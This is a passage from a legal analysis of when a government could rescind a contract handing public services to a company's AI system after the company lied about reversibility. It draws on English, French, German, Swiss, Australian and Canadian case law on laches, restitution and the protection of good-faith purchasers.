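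UNIDROIT (2016) is an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules of private law. Article 3.2.12 of its principles for international commercial contracts requires a party to give notice within a reasonable time, rather than a fixed period, after it knew the relevant facts, could not have been unaware of them, or "became capable of acting freely".

The table below shows the outcomes for the invented example, with a contract in year 0, discovery in year 4 and an attempt to rescind in year 6. The company is assumed to have lied in every row except the second. The dates are only illustrations because separate rules often govern public contracts.

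| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline | Rescission in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, fraud | Six years from discovery, or less if laches applies | Year 10 at the latest | In time, unless the delay has made it unjust |
| England, innocent misrepresentation | A reasonable time from the contract, if *Leaf* applies | About year 5 | Probably late |
| France | Five years from discovery | Year 9 | In time |
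| Germany | One year from discovery | Year 5 | Late |
| Switzerland | One year from discovery | Year 5 | Late |
| UNIDROIT Principles | A reasonable time from knowledge | No fixed date | Arguable |

So a French court could still hear the claim a year or more after a German court would have rejected it as late. If the company had written its six-month letter promptly in year 4, the French claim would have been late too.

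The cut-offs matter more if the lie lasts longer. If the government had discovered the truth only in year 11, its right to undo the handover would already have expired under German law, but it would have had until year 16 under French law.

### Dependence that does not end

The farm worker Wynne Evans spent his whole working life, from the age of fourteen, with one family on their Welsh farm. He lived there until he died in 2006, aged 79. He gave the owners, Mr and Mrs Lloyd, some of his property, and relatives later challenged the gift (Judge Keyser, 2013).

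The challenge failed. The judge also concluded that if the Lloyds had held undue influence over Evans, it would have lasted until he died. According to Law Journals' *Evans & ors v Lloyd & anr* (2013), time for laches therefore could not have started before then. The relatives would still have lost, because they sued almost six years after his death and conduct on their side in the meantime counted against them.

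A country that never stopped depending on an AI system might argue that, for the same reason, time never started to run against it. That argument works only on certain facts. In the invented example, the country complains that the company lied, so time started in year 4, when the country found out, even though by then it could not manage without the system. Section 124 does not delay the start for a victim who knows the truth but is not in a position to act on it. The UNIDROIT wording about acting freely is more promising for the country, although it fits a victim of threats better than a customer with no other supplier.

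The argument would be stronger if the company had been the government's trusted adviser on whether to agree to the handover, and its system still wrote the advice that ministers relied on. That looks much more like the sisterhood case. An English court might find that the influence had never ended, and that time had not begun to run even after thirty years.

Countries differ on when the time limit starts for a party whose dependence was exploited. In France, abusing another party's dependence to extract an excessive advantage can count as duress, so the five years would start only when the duress ended. Article 21 of the Swiss Code (droit-bilingue.ch, *Obligationenrecht*) gives a party whose need was exploited one year from the date of the contract, so that party could lose the right while still as needy as when it signed.

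Even a right that never expired might be of little use if the people who could take the work back had left. If the officials in the invented example left at a steady rate, 11,600 of them remained at the end of year 4, and 9,600 of those left during the next twelve months. Germany's one-year period, about the shortest available, would have been long enough for more than four-fifths of those remaining to leave. A government that looked only at the legal deadline would overestimate how long it had to undo the handover.

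A short deadline might therefore serve the country better than a long one. Losing the right after a year is harsh, but the threat of losing it gives ministers a reason to decide while some of the staff are still there.

### A claim more than a century old

In the Manitoba Act of 1870, Canada promised land to the children of the Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent who then made up most of the Red River settlement. The grants were supposed to give the children a head start over the settlers who were expected to arrive. Officials made repeated mistakes and took more than a decade to distribute the land, and the settlers came in the meantime. The Métis sued in 1981.

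In 2013, the Supreme Court of Canada held by six votes to two that neither limitation nor laches barred the Métis claim, as Harris (2013) reports in *Manitoba Métis Federation (Inc) v Attorney-General (Canada)*. The majority said that acquiescence, meaning acceptance by inaction, depends on knowledge, capacity and freedom. The Métis had lost so much power after 1870 that their delay did not show they had accepted what happened. Canada also had not changed its position in reliance on their silence.

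But the Métis asked only for a declaration that the government had failed in its duty, which they wanted to use in negotiations. The majority said that its reasoning on limitation would not have been available if they had asked for land or money. So the claim survived for more than a century partly because the Métis asked for so little. When the Oneida Nation asked for something closer to actual power, in *City of Sherrill v Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the United States Supreme Court counted the long delay against it.

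### Why claims should end

The two dissenting judges in the Métis case thought both laches and limitation applied, and they gave good reasons why old claims should fail. People need at some point to be secure against claims about the distant past, evidence disappears, and those with a grievance should have a reason to raise it while someone can still do something about it. If the Métis had sued at the time, the government might have been able to explain its delays or speed up the grants.

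*Speidell v. Henrici and Others, Trustees, etc* (1883), an American case about another religious community, illustrates the problem of evidence. A former member waited more than fifty years before he demanded an account of the community's property. Its founder, George Rapp, was perhaps the only person who could have answered him, and Rapp died seventeen years into that wait.

Similar things would happen after a handover. By year 20 the company would have replaced the original AI system several times, and the engineers who vouched for it would have left. The company would also have built data centres and turned down other work in the belief that the contract was safe. Documents reduce the problem of lost evidence, and the Canadian majority relied on the fact that most of the evidence about the Métis was in documents from the time. But documents do much less to reduce the harm of undoing a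 contract that the company has relied on.

Finality also helps the people who live under the arrangement, even if the company deserves no sympathy. A country would find it hard to plan a power station or a pension scheme if the arrangements for its basic services could always be challenged.

### Delay that the recipient caused

One objection is that a recipient should not profit from delay it caused. The Canadian majority took something like this view when it weighed the government's own conduct against its complaint about lateness. The dissenters answered that only someone accused of a wrong raises laches, so if the wrong itself defeated the defence, nobody could use it.

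The dissenters are right about that, but the objection can rest more narrowly on what the company did to cause the delay, rather than on the original lie. If the company hid the truth until year 4, those four years should not count against the country, and the rule that time starts at discovery already ensures this. If the company then spent two years promising to retrain officials, with no intention of doing so, those two years should not count either. Under a comparable UNIDROIT rule for contracts that depend on a future event, a party that prevents the event, contrary to good faith, cannot rely on the fact that it never happened.

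If the company confessed everything in year 4 and offered to help, and ministers did nothing because an election was coming, the government was responsible for the delay.

The case is harder when nobody acted in bad faith after the discovery. The company ran the system well, and the officials had little to do and left for other jobs. In a sense the company caused the delay, because its system made it easy for ministers to put off a decision. But it did so by performing the contract, so a rule against bad faith would not stop it from relying on the time that had passed.

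## Must everything be put back as it was?

Suppose the government acted in time and did nothing that affirmed the contract. The company can still object that rescission should put both sides back where they started, and that by year 6 this is impossible. The country has used six years of grid management, tax collection and benefits payments, and it cannot give them back.

This is the bar of *restitutio in integrum*, and here it concerns counter-restitution, meaning what the country must give back. Judges once insisted on the return of the thing itself, in its original condition. They now accept money in place of almost anything, so the company's objection is much weaker than it looks. The country's main difficulty is with what it would get back.

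### From the thing itself to its value

In *Clarke v Dickson* (1858), an investor had bought shares in a partnership because of a fraud. By the time he tried to return them, the partnership had become a company and was closing down. Mr Justice Crompton held that he could not have his money back, since the shares he was offering to return were no longer what he had bought. Crompton compared the investor to a butcher who buys live cattle, slaughters them, sells the meat and then discovers that the grazier deceived him. The butcher cannot recover the whole price, but has to keep the bargain and sue for his actual loss.

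A jury could still award the butcher damages for everything the deceit had cost him, so this was less harsh than it sounds. Courts of equity could not award damages at that time, so if they refused rescission they could do nothing for the victim. But they could take accounts, working out item by item what each side had gained and lost, which the common law courts had no means of doing. In *Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate Co* (1878), Lord Blackburn used this difference to explain to the House of Lords why equity was more flexible.

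A syndicate led by the Paris banker Émile d'Erlanger bought the lease of Sombrero, a Caribbean island with phosphate deposits, for £55,000. It set up a company and eight days later sold it the lease for £110,000. Erlanger controlled most of the board that approved the purchase, and public shareholders found out about the earlier price only after eight months. By then the company had mined phosphate that it could not return to the ground.

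The Lords let the company rescind anyway. It could return the island and account for the profits it had made there. Blackburn said that a court of equity gives relief whenever it can do what is "practically just", even if it cannot restore the parties precisely to their earlier positions. He added that a change in anyone's position counts much more against the victim if it happens after the victim has found out.

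Not all judges applied this generously. Smith, in *"Restitutio in Integrum" in Equitable Rescission*, describes an 1899 case in which a company sought to rescind its purchase of a nitrate works from its own promoters. The company had run the works for over two years and paid large dividends from it. Two of the three appeal judges refused rescission, but both indicated that they would have allowed it if the promoters had been fraudulent. Smith suggests that the English decisions make most sense if courts apply the requirement more strictly against a victim of an honest mistake than against a victim of fraud.

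Even a defrauded buyer could not always rescind. Smith contrasts two Canadian buyers. One bought a car that the seller described as a new 1913 model, although the factory had rebuilt it after an accident. She drove it for four months and could still return it with a payment for the wear. The other bought a car from a seller who falsely promised to insure it against fire. The car burned after eleven months, and the court refused rescission because he had no car to return.

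### *Spence v Crawford*

The House of Lords went furthest in a Scottish case of 1939. Spence and Crawford each owned half of a company's 5,850 shares. Crawford and an employee called Richardson arranged for the accounts to show a loss in a year when the company had made a profit, and Crawford used the false loss to buy Spence's shares for about half their value. About four years later, Richardson fell out with Crawford and told Spence what they had done.

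By then the company was more profitable and less risky. It had also issued new shares, bringing the total to 10,000, of which Richardson held 2,500. Spence's old holding of 2,925 shares would now give him just over 29 per cent of the company instead of half. But with Richardson's support he could outvote Crawford, who would lose control of a business he had helped to build.

The judges ordered Crawford to return the shares. They would not let him rely on dealings that his own fraud had made possible, and they thought he had little reason to complain about falling out with his accomplice. Spence would recover a smaller stake than he had sold, but this did not prevent rescission because he was content to take it.

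Crawford was still entitled to get back what he had paid. Lord Wright said in *Spence v Crawford* that a fraudulent defendant "must not be robbed", and that the aim was compensation rather than punishment. So a court can stop a liar from benefiting from changes he caused by lying, but it still makes the victim return the price.

### Fruit, songs and a Cadillac

In 1955 the High Court of Australia decided a case about Kruger's fruit shop. Kruger would probably have failed the test in *Clarke v Dickson* as soon as he sold any of the stock. In equity, the judges could put a price on the stock, and they did not hold the shop's decline against him because he had not caused it.

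Mr Justice Fullagar added, however, that a buyer who announces that he is rescinding but stays in possession must take reasonable care of the property, because the seller may be getting it back. If he neglects it, the court may refuse rescission or make him pay for the damage. The buyer need not stay for ever, and Kruger did not have to keep running a failing shop without pay, but a buyer should not leave without telling the seller.

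The country would have a similar duty to look after any equipment or data that belonged to the company. Under Fullagar's reasoning, the company had no duty to keep the country's officials in practice during the six years before anyone tried to rescind.

Services are harder to return than shops. In *O'Sullivan v Management Agency and Music Limited*, a mid-1980s case, a young singer had signed management and recording agreements under undue influence. The managers had spent years making him famous, so the Court of Appeal could not restore the parties to their original positions, but it still set the agreements aside. It made the managers account for their profits but let them deduct reasonable pay for their work, including some profit.

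*O'Sullivan* is the closest of these decisions to the invented example, because the wrongdoer's main contribution was skilled work over several years. By its reasoning, a company that lied to get the job of running a tax system should still receive a fair price for the work that was useful, though it is natural to object that it should get nothing.

The modern English approach is clearest in *Salt v Stratstone* (2015). Mr Salt bought a Cadillac that a dealer described as brand new, though it was about two years old. The dealer argued that he could not return the car because he had since registered it. The Court of Appeal held that registration is only a legal status and had not altered the car, as Davies and Hare explain in *Limits of rescission for misrepresentation*. Salt had also used the car, but the dealer could be compensated for that with money. Davies and Hare add that the dealer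 should in principle bear the fall in the car's value. *Rescission for Misrepresentation*, a 2016 Cambridge University Press note, similarly reports that a fall in the value of the thing sold does not by itself bar rescission.

The judges in *Salt* also doubted Lord Justice Denning's reasoning in the case of the supposed Constable. They thought lapse of time prevents rescission only if it amounts to laches. This would help the country considerably if the company had made an honest mistake about whether officials could resume the work, since the country would no longer lose its right to rescind just because a reasonable time had passed after the purchase.

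### Papers that no longer exist

Some things have no obvious price. In *Halpern v Halpern*, members of an Orthodox Jewish family settled an inheritance dispute before a rabbinical court. One term required the destruction of all documents about the dispute (Tettenborn 2006, *Duress and restitutio*). When one side sued on the settlement, the other said it had agreed under duress. The first side answered that nobody could restore the parties to their original positions because the documents were gone.

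The trial judge in *Halpern and Another v Halpern and others* (2006) accepted that a victim of duress must be able to make counter-restitution. He reasoned that rescission has to put both parties where they would have been without the contract. He also saw no reason why a victim of threats should be better off than a victim of fraud, who must meet the same condition.

In 2007, the Court of Appeal agreed with him that duress has no special rule, but it reversed the result, holding in *Halpern and others v Halpern and Another (No 2)* that rescission was still possible. Restoring both parties to their original positions might not be the main aim in every case. As Litigation Letter's *Counter-restitution for rescission* reports, the judges said it would be surprising if the law had no suitable remedy for someone who had agreed under improper pressure. They left the form of the remedy to be decided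 after a court had established what the pressure was.

The decision prevents a defendant from ending the case at the start by pointing to something that no longer exists. But its usefulness is limited, because the judges did not have to say what the victim should pay for the missing papers.

In *Hulton v Hulton* (1917), a wife wanted to rescind a separation deed because of her husband's fraud, but the parties had destroyed letters under the deed. Lord Justice Scrutton pointed out that the husband had been anxious to have them destroyed, so he could not rely on their loss to keep the deed in force. A company that had insisted on a clause requiring the government to erase its old tax software would be in much the same position.

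### Sharing a loss

The parties in *Cheese v Thomas* (1994) shared the fall in value, whereas in Salt's case the wrongdoer bore it. An elderly man put £43,000 towards an £83,000 house where he was to live for the rest of his life. His great-nephew raised the other £40,000 with a mortgage and became the sole owner. When the great-nephew fell behind on the payments, his great-uncle asked for his money back. The courts set the arrangement aside for undue influence, but the property market had fallen and the house sold for only £55,400.

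The loss was £27,600. If the great-nephew had repaid the full £43,000, only £12,400 of the sale money would have been left towards his mortgage, and he would have borne the entire loss. The Court of Appeal instead divided the proceeds in proportion to what each had put in:

- Mr Cheese received 43/83 of £55,400, which is about £28,700. He lost about £14,300.
- Mr Thomas's share was 40/83, or about £26,700. He lost about £13,300.

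The judges treated the purchase as a joint venture and did not think the great-nephew had behaved dishonourably. Neither point would help a company that lied to sell a service. But some handovers might resemble the house purchase more closely. If a government and an honest supplier had both paid towards a data centre that proved nearly worthless, a court that set the arrangement aside might well make them share the loss.

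### The sum for the invented example

The country has paid 5 billion a year for six years, or 30 billion in total, and wants it back. In exchange, it must return the value of the service it received, which was 4.5 billion a year, or 27 billion in total. The company therefore owes the country 3 billion, plus interest.

Damages for fraud, at half a billion a year, would come to the same amount as rescission before interest, so the money is no reason to prefer rescission.

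The result changes if the fee was different. A supplier that wanted to become indispensable might charge less than the service was worth, at least at first.

| Annual fee | Fees over six years | Value of the service | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 30 billion | 27 billion | Company owes 3 billion |
| 4.5 billion | 27 billion | 27 billion | Nothing |
| 3 billion | 18 billion | 27 billion | Country owes 9 billion |
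| Free | Nothing | 27 billion | Country owes 27 billion |

On this calculation, a country that accepted a free service would owe the most if it undid the deal. A court might well refuse to make a deceived customer pay more than the agreed price, particularly if the supplier was fraudulent. Still, a government that assumed a free trial carried no risk could face a dispute over payment.

The company might also ask for credit for money it spent believing the contract was safe. Bant (2012), in *Reconsidering the Role of Election in Rescission*, explains that the requirement of *restitutio in integrum* covers harmful changes in a party's position even if they did not benefit the other side. An honest company that had built a data centre it could not use for anything else would have a reasonable claim. A fraudulent company would have difficulty claiming credit, since Crawford could not rely on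 what he had done under cover of his fraud. The company would probably bear the risk of anything it built after the country gave notice in year 6.

### What the country would get back

In all these calculations, the judges were mainly concerned with what the claimant could return to the defendant. In *The Western Bank of Scotland v Addie* (1867), Lord Cranworth said that the party seeking relief must be "able to put those against whom it is asked in the same situation" as before. According to Smith, the judges in *Spence v Crawford* said expressly that "no stress" was placed on whether the claimant was restored. A claimant is entitled to full restoration but can settle for less, as Spence did.

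So this bar mainly protects the recipient. The country passes the test easily, because what it received was services, and it can pay a fair sum of money for them. If nothing else stood in the way, an English court could set the handover aside in year 6 and order the company to give up control of the grid, taxes and benefits.

The country would then have control of three systems that its remaining 2,000 officials could not run. Rules about counter-restitution don't deal with this, because they cover what the country owes, and it has lost its own ability to run the systems. The Canadian whose car burned could not rescind because he had nothing to give back, whereas the country could rescind but might not be able to use what it recovered.

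The company's 3 billion could usefully pay for recruitment and training, but a payment in year 6 does not produce experienced grid engineers that year. Money was a better substitute for the missing phosphate, because it left the seller about as well off as if he had the phosphate.

Lord Wright suggested that courts can order the return of property as long as its "substantial identity" remains. Spence's shares were still shares in the same company, although the company had changed. Whether the country's control is still the same thing in year 6 depends on what "control" means. The country's legal authority would come back intact, but its practical ability to use that authority would not.

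The country would have to keep using the system in the meantime. If it gave notice in year 6 and needed four more years to rebuild its staff, it would receive another 18 billion worth of service, and the company would expect payment for it. The contract would be gone, but the same company would still be running the same systems for about the same money. The country would be free to leave when it was ready and would no longer owe the extra half a billion a year, but it would govern itself again only if it rebuilt the staff.

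### Should inability to give back prevent rescission?

Tamblyn would remove counter-restitution from the list of bars. Under his reform, the court would first cancel the contract, including any obligations not yet performed. The victim could then claim back what it had paid through the law of unjust enrichment, which requires people to return benefits they have no good reason to keep. At that stage the wrongdoer could demand the value of what it had supplied. If the victim could not pay, it might recover nothing, but it would still be free of future obligations.

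He thinks this is also tidier. When a mistake makes a contract void, or a later event makes it impossible to perform, contract law determines what has happened to the contract, and other rules govern the repayment of money. He sees no good reason to treat contracts obtained by lies or threats differently.

Tamblyn adds two difficulties that he says equity's flexible approach does not solve. One is that counter-restitution sometimes amounts to performing the same contract again. If someone buys services at the market price under duress and then has to pay the market price for them on rescission, they end up in the same position the threats put them in. Courts have made an exception for such cases, and he takes the need for one as a sign that the rule is flawed.

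The other difficulty is that some victims cannot afford to pay, and the sum can be large. In a dispute that Davies and Hare describe, Deutsche Bank claimed about $177 million from a borrower under a loan agreement. The borrower said it had agreed only because the bank falsely represented that a benchmark interest rate was genuine. Even if the borrower was right, it would have to return about $120 million of the money it had borrowed, so the Court of Appeal ordered it to pay that amount before the trial.

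Tamblyn's solution to both difficulties is subjective devaluation, which allows people to say that they would never have chosen to buy a benefit at its market price. It is meant to protect them from having to pay for things that others have imposed on them.

It would help the country only up to a point. A person forced to buy a yacht can say that they never wanted one, but a country needs electricity and has to collect taxes, so it could hardly argue that the service was worth nothing. If its own officials would have done the work for 4 billion a year, it could argue that the service was worth only that much to it, or 24 billion over six years. The company would then owe it 6 billion instead of 3 billion.

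On the received view, a contract can be rescinded only if each side returns what it has received. Bant says that rescission is always mutual in this way. The trial judge in *Halpern* relied on the same logic, and the Court of Appeal treated mutual return as a condition in *Dunbar Bank Plc v Nadeem and Another* (1998), an undue influence case. Part of the reason is fairness to the recipient. If a supplier did most of its work in the first year and was to be paid over ten, cancelling the contract would take away its payments while the customer kept the work. Tamblyn would answer that the supplier can bring its own claim for unjust enrichment, but that claim may be worth little if the customer cannot pay or is entitled to value the work at much less than it cost.

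Tamblyn has the stronger argument on partly performed contracts, but his reform would make less difference to the country than one might expect. With a fee of 5 billion, the company owes the country money, so the received view does not prevent the country from rescinding. The reform would matter in the lower half of the table, to a poor country that had accepted a cheap system and could not raise 9 billion to get out of the contract.

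### Compensation instead of return

In *Mahoney v Purnell* (1996), a man had sold his share of a hotel business to his son-in-law under undue influence. The business had since changed hands and the company had gone into liquidation, so the court could not usefully give him his shares back. The judge instead awarded him the value of what he had given up, minus what he had received for it.

This works well for a hotel, because hotels are bought and sold and so have a market price. The ability to govern a country has none. A judge could estimate the cost of hiring and training a new tax service, and an award of that amount might be very useful. But if the company paid it and kept control, it would in effect have bought the country's power to govern itself, at a price chosen by a court, after obtaining that power by lying. A hotelier can use the proceeds of a forced sale to retire or buy another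 hotel, but it is hard to think of anything equivalent that a population could buy.

### Damages in lieu of rescission

Under section 2(2) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, an English judge may keep the contract in force and award damages instead of rescission if that would be fair. This power covers negligent and innocent misrepresentations, according to Clyde & Co's *Misrepresentation* (2015). The judge must consider the nature of the misrepresentation, the loss it would cause if the contract continued, and the loss that rescission would cause the other party.

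In *William Sindall v Cambridgeshire County Council* (1994), a builder had bought land for about £5 million. After the market collapsed, the builder discovered a sewer that would have cost about £18,000 to move. The Court of Appeal found no misrepresentation, but said that if there had been one, it would have awarded damages and made the builder keep the land. Rescission would have let the builder escape a very bad investment because of a small problem.

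The company in the invented example could not use this section if it had lied. If it had been honest but mistaken, it would argue that the flaw was like the sewer and offer to pay for training a reserve staff. That could be a good offer if the training took place and the staff could then take over. But diverting the sewer gives the builder everything it thought it had bought, while a country given a cheque would still be bound by the contract and unable to take back control as it had been promised.

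The Court of Appeal decided in *Salt* that a judge can use this power to award damages in place of rescission only if the right to rescind still exists at the time of the award. A party that has lost that right through affirmation or delay therefore cannot get these damages either, although it may have other claims.

### Undoing only part

A country might prefer to take back only taxes and benefits, where mistakes would be less immediately dangerous, and leave the grid with the company. English law does not allow this through rescission. In *TSB Bank v Camfield* (1995), a wife had agreed to let a bank use the family home as security because she believed she could owe at most £15,000. The document contained no such limit. The bank argued that the court should hold her to the £15,000 she had been willing to risk, but the judges set the whole security aside.

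The High Court of Australia took the opposite approach in the same year, in *Vadasz v Pioneer Concrete*. Vadasz had guaranteed all of a company's debts to its concrete supplier, past and future, after the supplier told him the guarantee covered only future ones. The judges released him from the past debts but held him to the future ones, because they thought he should not get out of an obligation he had always been willing to accept. Tamblyn thinks that if this was the fair result, the court should have reached it by correcting the document or by holding both sides to their shared assumption. In his view, partial rescission imposes a contract the parties never made.

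The High Court of Australia held in an older case that if a transaction consists of successive agreements, rescinding it means returning the parties substantially to where they were before the first one. So a country that gave the company the grid in year 0, taxes in year 2 and benefits in year 3, all as parts of one transaction, could not ask a court to cancel only the last step.

Under the Australian approach to partial rescission, courts hold people to the bargain they thought they were making. The country thought it was agreeing to a service that its officials could take back at any time, so a court could strike out any clause that prevented it from ending the service early. The country would then be legally free to do so. Vadasz was better off as soon as the judges released him from the old debts, but the country would have to train several thousand people before it could use its freedom.

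## What if other people have come to rely on the handover?

By year 6, people other than the country and the company have bought things, signed contracts and made plans around the AI system, and most of them had nothing to do with the lie. The last of the four bars protects some of these people, mainly honest buyers.

Suppose a second company bought the operator in year 3, before anyone in government knew of the deceit. In the same year, a neighbouring country signed a ten-year contract for the operator's electricity. Meanwhile, several million pensioners came to live on payments that only the operator's system could make. This bar protects the pensioners least, even though they have the most to lose if the country takes control back badly.

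### Honest buyers

Under section 21 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, someone who buys goods from a person who does not own them normally "acquires no better title to the goods than the seller had", so even an honest buyer does not become the owner of goods bought from a thief.

Section 23 of the Act deals with a seller whose title is voidable. The seller owns the goods until the victim rescinds, and so can pass ownership to someone else. A buyer who buys the goods before then keeps them if they acted in good faith and had no notice of the defect in the seller's title.

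The buyer must also have given value. *Return Of Consideration Placing In Statu Quo Continued*, from an older American handbook, applies this strictly, denying protection to a creditor who seizes the goods or accepts them in payment of an old debt, presumably because that creditor gave nothing new. Good faith means honesty, so a careless buyer can still act in good faith.

Notice is harder to define. The Privy Council's *Crédit Agricole Corporation and Investment Bank v Papadimitriou* (2015) concerned stolen property, not a voidable sale, but the same idea applies. Robin Symes, a London art dealer, secretly sold a furniture collection belonging to his late partner's mother for $15 million. About $10.3 million of the proceeds passed through companies in Panama and a foundation in Liechtenstein to a bank in Gibraltar, where it secured a loan to Symes's business.

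The bank's staff were honest, but the bank still had to pay. Symes wanted the loan so that he could repay another bank, which he could have done with a simple transfer. A reasonable banker would have asked why he needed such an expensive chain of companies, and would have concluded that he was laundering money. The judges said that a bank must make inquiries if there is a "serious possibility" that someone else has a right to the property, which means more than a bare possibility but less than a probability. The bank had to prove that it lacked notice.

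*Appraising the Market Overt Exception* quotes Lord Justice Denning, who said in 1949 that two principles had competed in English law, protecting property and protecting commercial transactions. The second principle can let an honest buyer defeat an honest owner. The American handbook adds that when one of two innocent people must suffer, the loss should fall on the one who made the fraud possible. This is a little harsh on an owner who merely trusted a cheque, but the argument is stronger against a government that handed over its tax system without testing whether it could take it back.

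### Who kept the Jaguar

Whether Caldwell could recover the Jaguar that Norris had obtained with a bad cheque depended on two days in January 1960.

- 13 January: Caldwell goes to the police. Norris sells the car to Motobella, a dealer that has notice of the defect in his title.
- 15 January: Motobella sells the car to G. & C. Finance, which has no such notice.
- 20 January: The car turns up with a director of Motobella at the wheel.
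- 13 August: Car & Universal Finance buys it.

Motobella had notice, so Caldwell could have recovered the car from it at any time. G. & C. bought the car honestly on 15 January, but the Court of Appeal held that Caldwell had already rescinded the sale to Norris on the 13th, so G. & C. did not become the owner. If Caldwell had waited until the 16th, G. & C. would have had a good title to pass on in August, and he could only have pursued Norris for the money. On Swadling's view, a seller cannot take title back by his own act, so Caldwell's speed would have made no difference and G. & C. would have won.

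The trial judge's second reason for deciding in Caldwell's favour was that Motobella was acting as G. & C.'s agent when it checked the title, so G. & C. had notice of whatever Motobella knew. The appeal judges rejected this reasoning because a seller does not normally investigate its own title on the buyer's behalf.

Lord Justice Sellers saw nothing unjust in the result, because G. & C. had apparently never seen the car and had hired it out to a man who may not have existed. He also suggested that it might be time for legislation to divide such losses between the innocent parties. The law at the time gave the car to one of them and left the other to try to recover its loss by suing someone else.

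The country could not have acted as fast as Caldwell, because it did not discover the lie until year 4. Honest buyers could acquire rights until then, and could continue to do so if ministers kept the discovery to themselves, since a buyer in year 5 would still lack notice. Publishing the truth promptly would protect the country even before it decided whether to rescind.

### Creditors of a failed company

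*Oakes v Turquand* (1867) extended protection to people who had not bought the property. *The Deep Veins of the Sons of Gwalia Litigation* (Di Lernia, 2009) traces the case and its effects. Overend, Gurney & Co., a London finance house, sold shares to the public with a prospectus that left out the facts investors most needed. When it failed, Oakes, who had bought shares directly from the company, was listed as a member liable to contribute to its debts, and he asked the court to remove his name.

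The House of Lords agreed that the prospectus was deceptive but refused to let Oakes rescind. A void contract would never have made him a member, but this one was only voidable, so he remained a member until he rescinded it. By the time he tried, the company had collapsed and its creditors' rights had intervened. The judges relied on an earlier case in which Lord Campbell had said that creditors gave credit to a bank because they trusted that people like Oakes were shareholders.

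In *Tennent v City of Glasgow Bank* (1879), the Lords moved the cut-off earlier, to when an insolvent company stops payment, even if winding up has not begun. Another investor in the same bank, who had paid about £9,000 for his stock and then had to pay £20,000 towards the bank's debts, claimed damages instead of rescission. He lost in the House of Lords in *Houldsworth v. Liquidators of the City of Glasgow Bank* (1880). Lord Selborne pointed out that the other shareholders, who would have to pay the damages, were as innocent of the fraud as the investor was.

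Di Lernia criticises these decisions for treating shareholders as partners, when legislation had already begun to separate a company from its members. While a company was solvent, shareholders could sell their shares and no creditor could stop them. Courts have since treated deceived investors more favourably. In *Sons of Gwalia Ltd v Luka Margaretic and ING Investment Management LLC* (2007), the High Court of Australia let them claim damages on an equal footing with other creditors, although damages compensate them without undoing the purchase.

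The Overend case is most relevant to a handover that several countries share. Suppose twelve governments set up an AI-run grid together and promise its lenders that they will cover its debts. One learns that the promoters deceived it, but only because the grid has failed. By analogy with *Oakes*, it could not withdraw and leave the other eleven to pay. The rule is understandable, but members of an enterprise often discover a deceit only when the enterprise collapses, and by then they may have lost the right to leave.

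### People who paid nothing

If Norris had given the Jaguar to his sister on 15 January, Caldwell could have recovered it from her even if she had been as innocent as G. & C. and he had waited until the 16th to rescind. She would have lost a gift, whereas G. & C. stood to lose the price it had paid. Courts make a similar distinction when the dispute is between the original parties. According to *Van der Merwe v Goldman & anr* (2016), the more generous equitable rules for undoing a mistaken transfer apply only if the recipient gave nothing in return.

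A buyer can also lose this protection later. In *Independent Trustee Services Ltd v GP Noble Trustees Ltd & ors* (2012), a man behind the theft of £52 million from pension schemes had used some of the money to pay his former wife's divorce settlement. She knew nothing of the thefts and had given up her other financial claims in exchange, so she counted as a buyer. She later had the settlement set aside because he had hidden assets from her. That undid the exchange, so she lost her protection against the pension schemes.

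The right to rescind can also extend to money that has passed to someone else. In the High Court of Justice's *Vale SA & Ors v Steinmetz & Ors* (2020), a mining company had paid $500 million for a stake in an iron-ore venture in Guinea, and alleged that the seller had concealed bribery. It claimed money that had passed to the seller's owners. They conceded, for that hearing only, that they were not good-faith purchasers and that the right to rescind could in principle reach what they had received. If the operator in the invented example had given part of its fees to a sister company for nothing, the country could try to recover that money in the same way.

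### Rights and reliance

The second company's position depends on what it bought. If it bought shares in the operator, the operator is still the party that deceived the country, and the country can still rescind the contract with the operator. The second company keeps its shares, which are then worth less, and may have a claim against whoever sold them. If it instead took over the contract, it would generally get no better rights than the operator had, including against a claim to rescind.

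Equipment is different. Suppose the country had sold its control rooms to the operator as part of the handover, and the operator had resold them to the second company in year 3. If the second company paid for them without notice, it would own them outright. The country could then regain the authority to run the grid but have to rent the control rooms.

The second company might have trouble proving that it lacked notice. If the officials left at a steady rate, 28,800 of the 50,000 had gone by the end of year 3. A careful buyer would have read the assurance that officials could resume the work at any time, and could have compared it with the number still employed. The departures might give such a buyer serious reason to ask whether the assurance was false in year 0, though they do not prove that it was.

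The neighbouring country has a contract with the operator but no property rights in the grid, so this bar would not protect its future supplies. It has already used and paid for the electricity delivered so far. If the operator can no longer deliver, the neighbour can claim damages from it. The result could change if the neighbour had leased a power line, since a lease is a property right. It could also change if the operator had signed as the country's agent, because the country would then owe the electricity itself.

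The pensioners' right to a pension comes from legislation and is a right against the state, whoever runs the computers. Rescission would not change that right, though the pensioners might be left without money for food if the payments stopped. Overend's creditors, like the pensioners, had only relied on other people's arrangements, but legislation let them look to every registered member for payment once the company failed. The pensioners have no comparable right to be paid by this particular operator.

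### Can anyone lack notice of a public handover?

In the invented example, notice depends on whether people knew about the company's lie, which it hid until year 4. Everyone knows that an AI system runs the grid, but that does not give them notice of the lie. A newspaper report in year 2 accusing the company of lying might not give them notice either, because the Privy Council distinguished notice of a claim from notice of a right. However, a detailed and credible accusation could still oblige a buyer to ask questions.

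If the truth is public after year 4, anyone who then buys from the operator can hardly claim ignorance. But a protected purchaser can sell the property free of the earlier claim, even to a buyer who knows about it. So if the second company owned the control rooms outright, a third company could buy them from it in year 5 knowing everything. Without this rule, the second company would own something it could not easily sell.

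In some handovers, the defect would be obvious. If everyone could see that a government signed because it already depended on the supplier, an outsider who dealt with the supplier would know the facts that made the contract voidable. The defence of good-faith purchase would then give that outsider little help.

### Citizens born afterwards

A child born in year 2 has bought nothing from the operator. She is a member of the wronged party rather than an outsider, because the state that signed the contract remains the same legal person as its citizens die and others are born. She inherits the state's right to rescind, subject to any effect of earlier delay.

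But by year 40, most people of working age would have grown up with the system. Nobody deceived them personally, they have planned their lives around it, and they would bear the burden of replacing it. In those respects they are more like Overend's creditors than like Oakes.

The creditors needed protection from a decision that Oakes wanted to make for himself, whereas later citizens would make the decision themselves, provided they still had a parliament able to make it. If most of them preferred to keep the system, they could choose not to rescind, without needing a third-party bar. A minority who depended on the system more than the rest might need protection, but so might the minority in any large public reform.

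### AI systems with interests of their own

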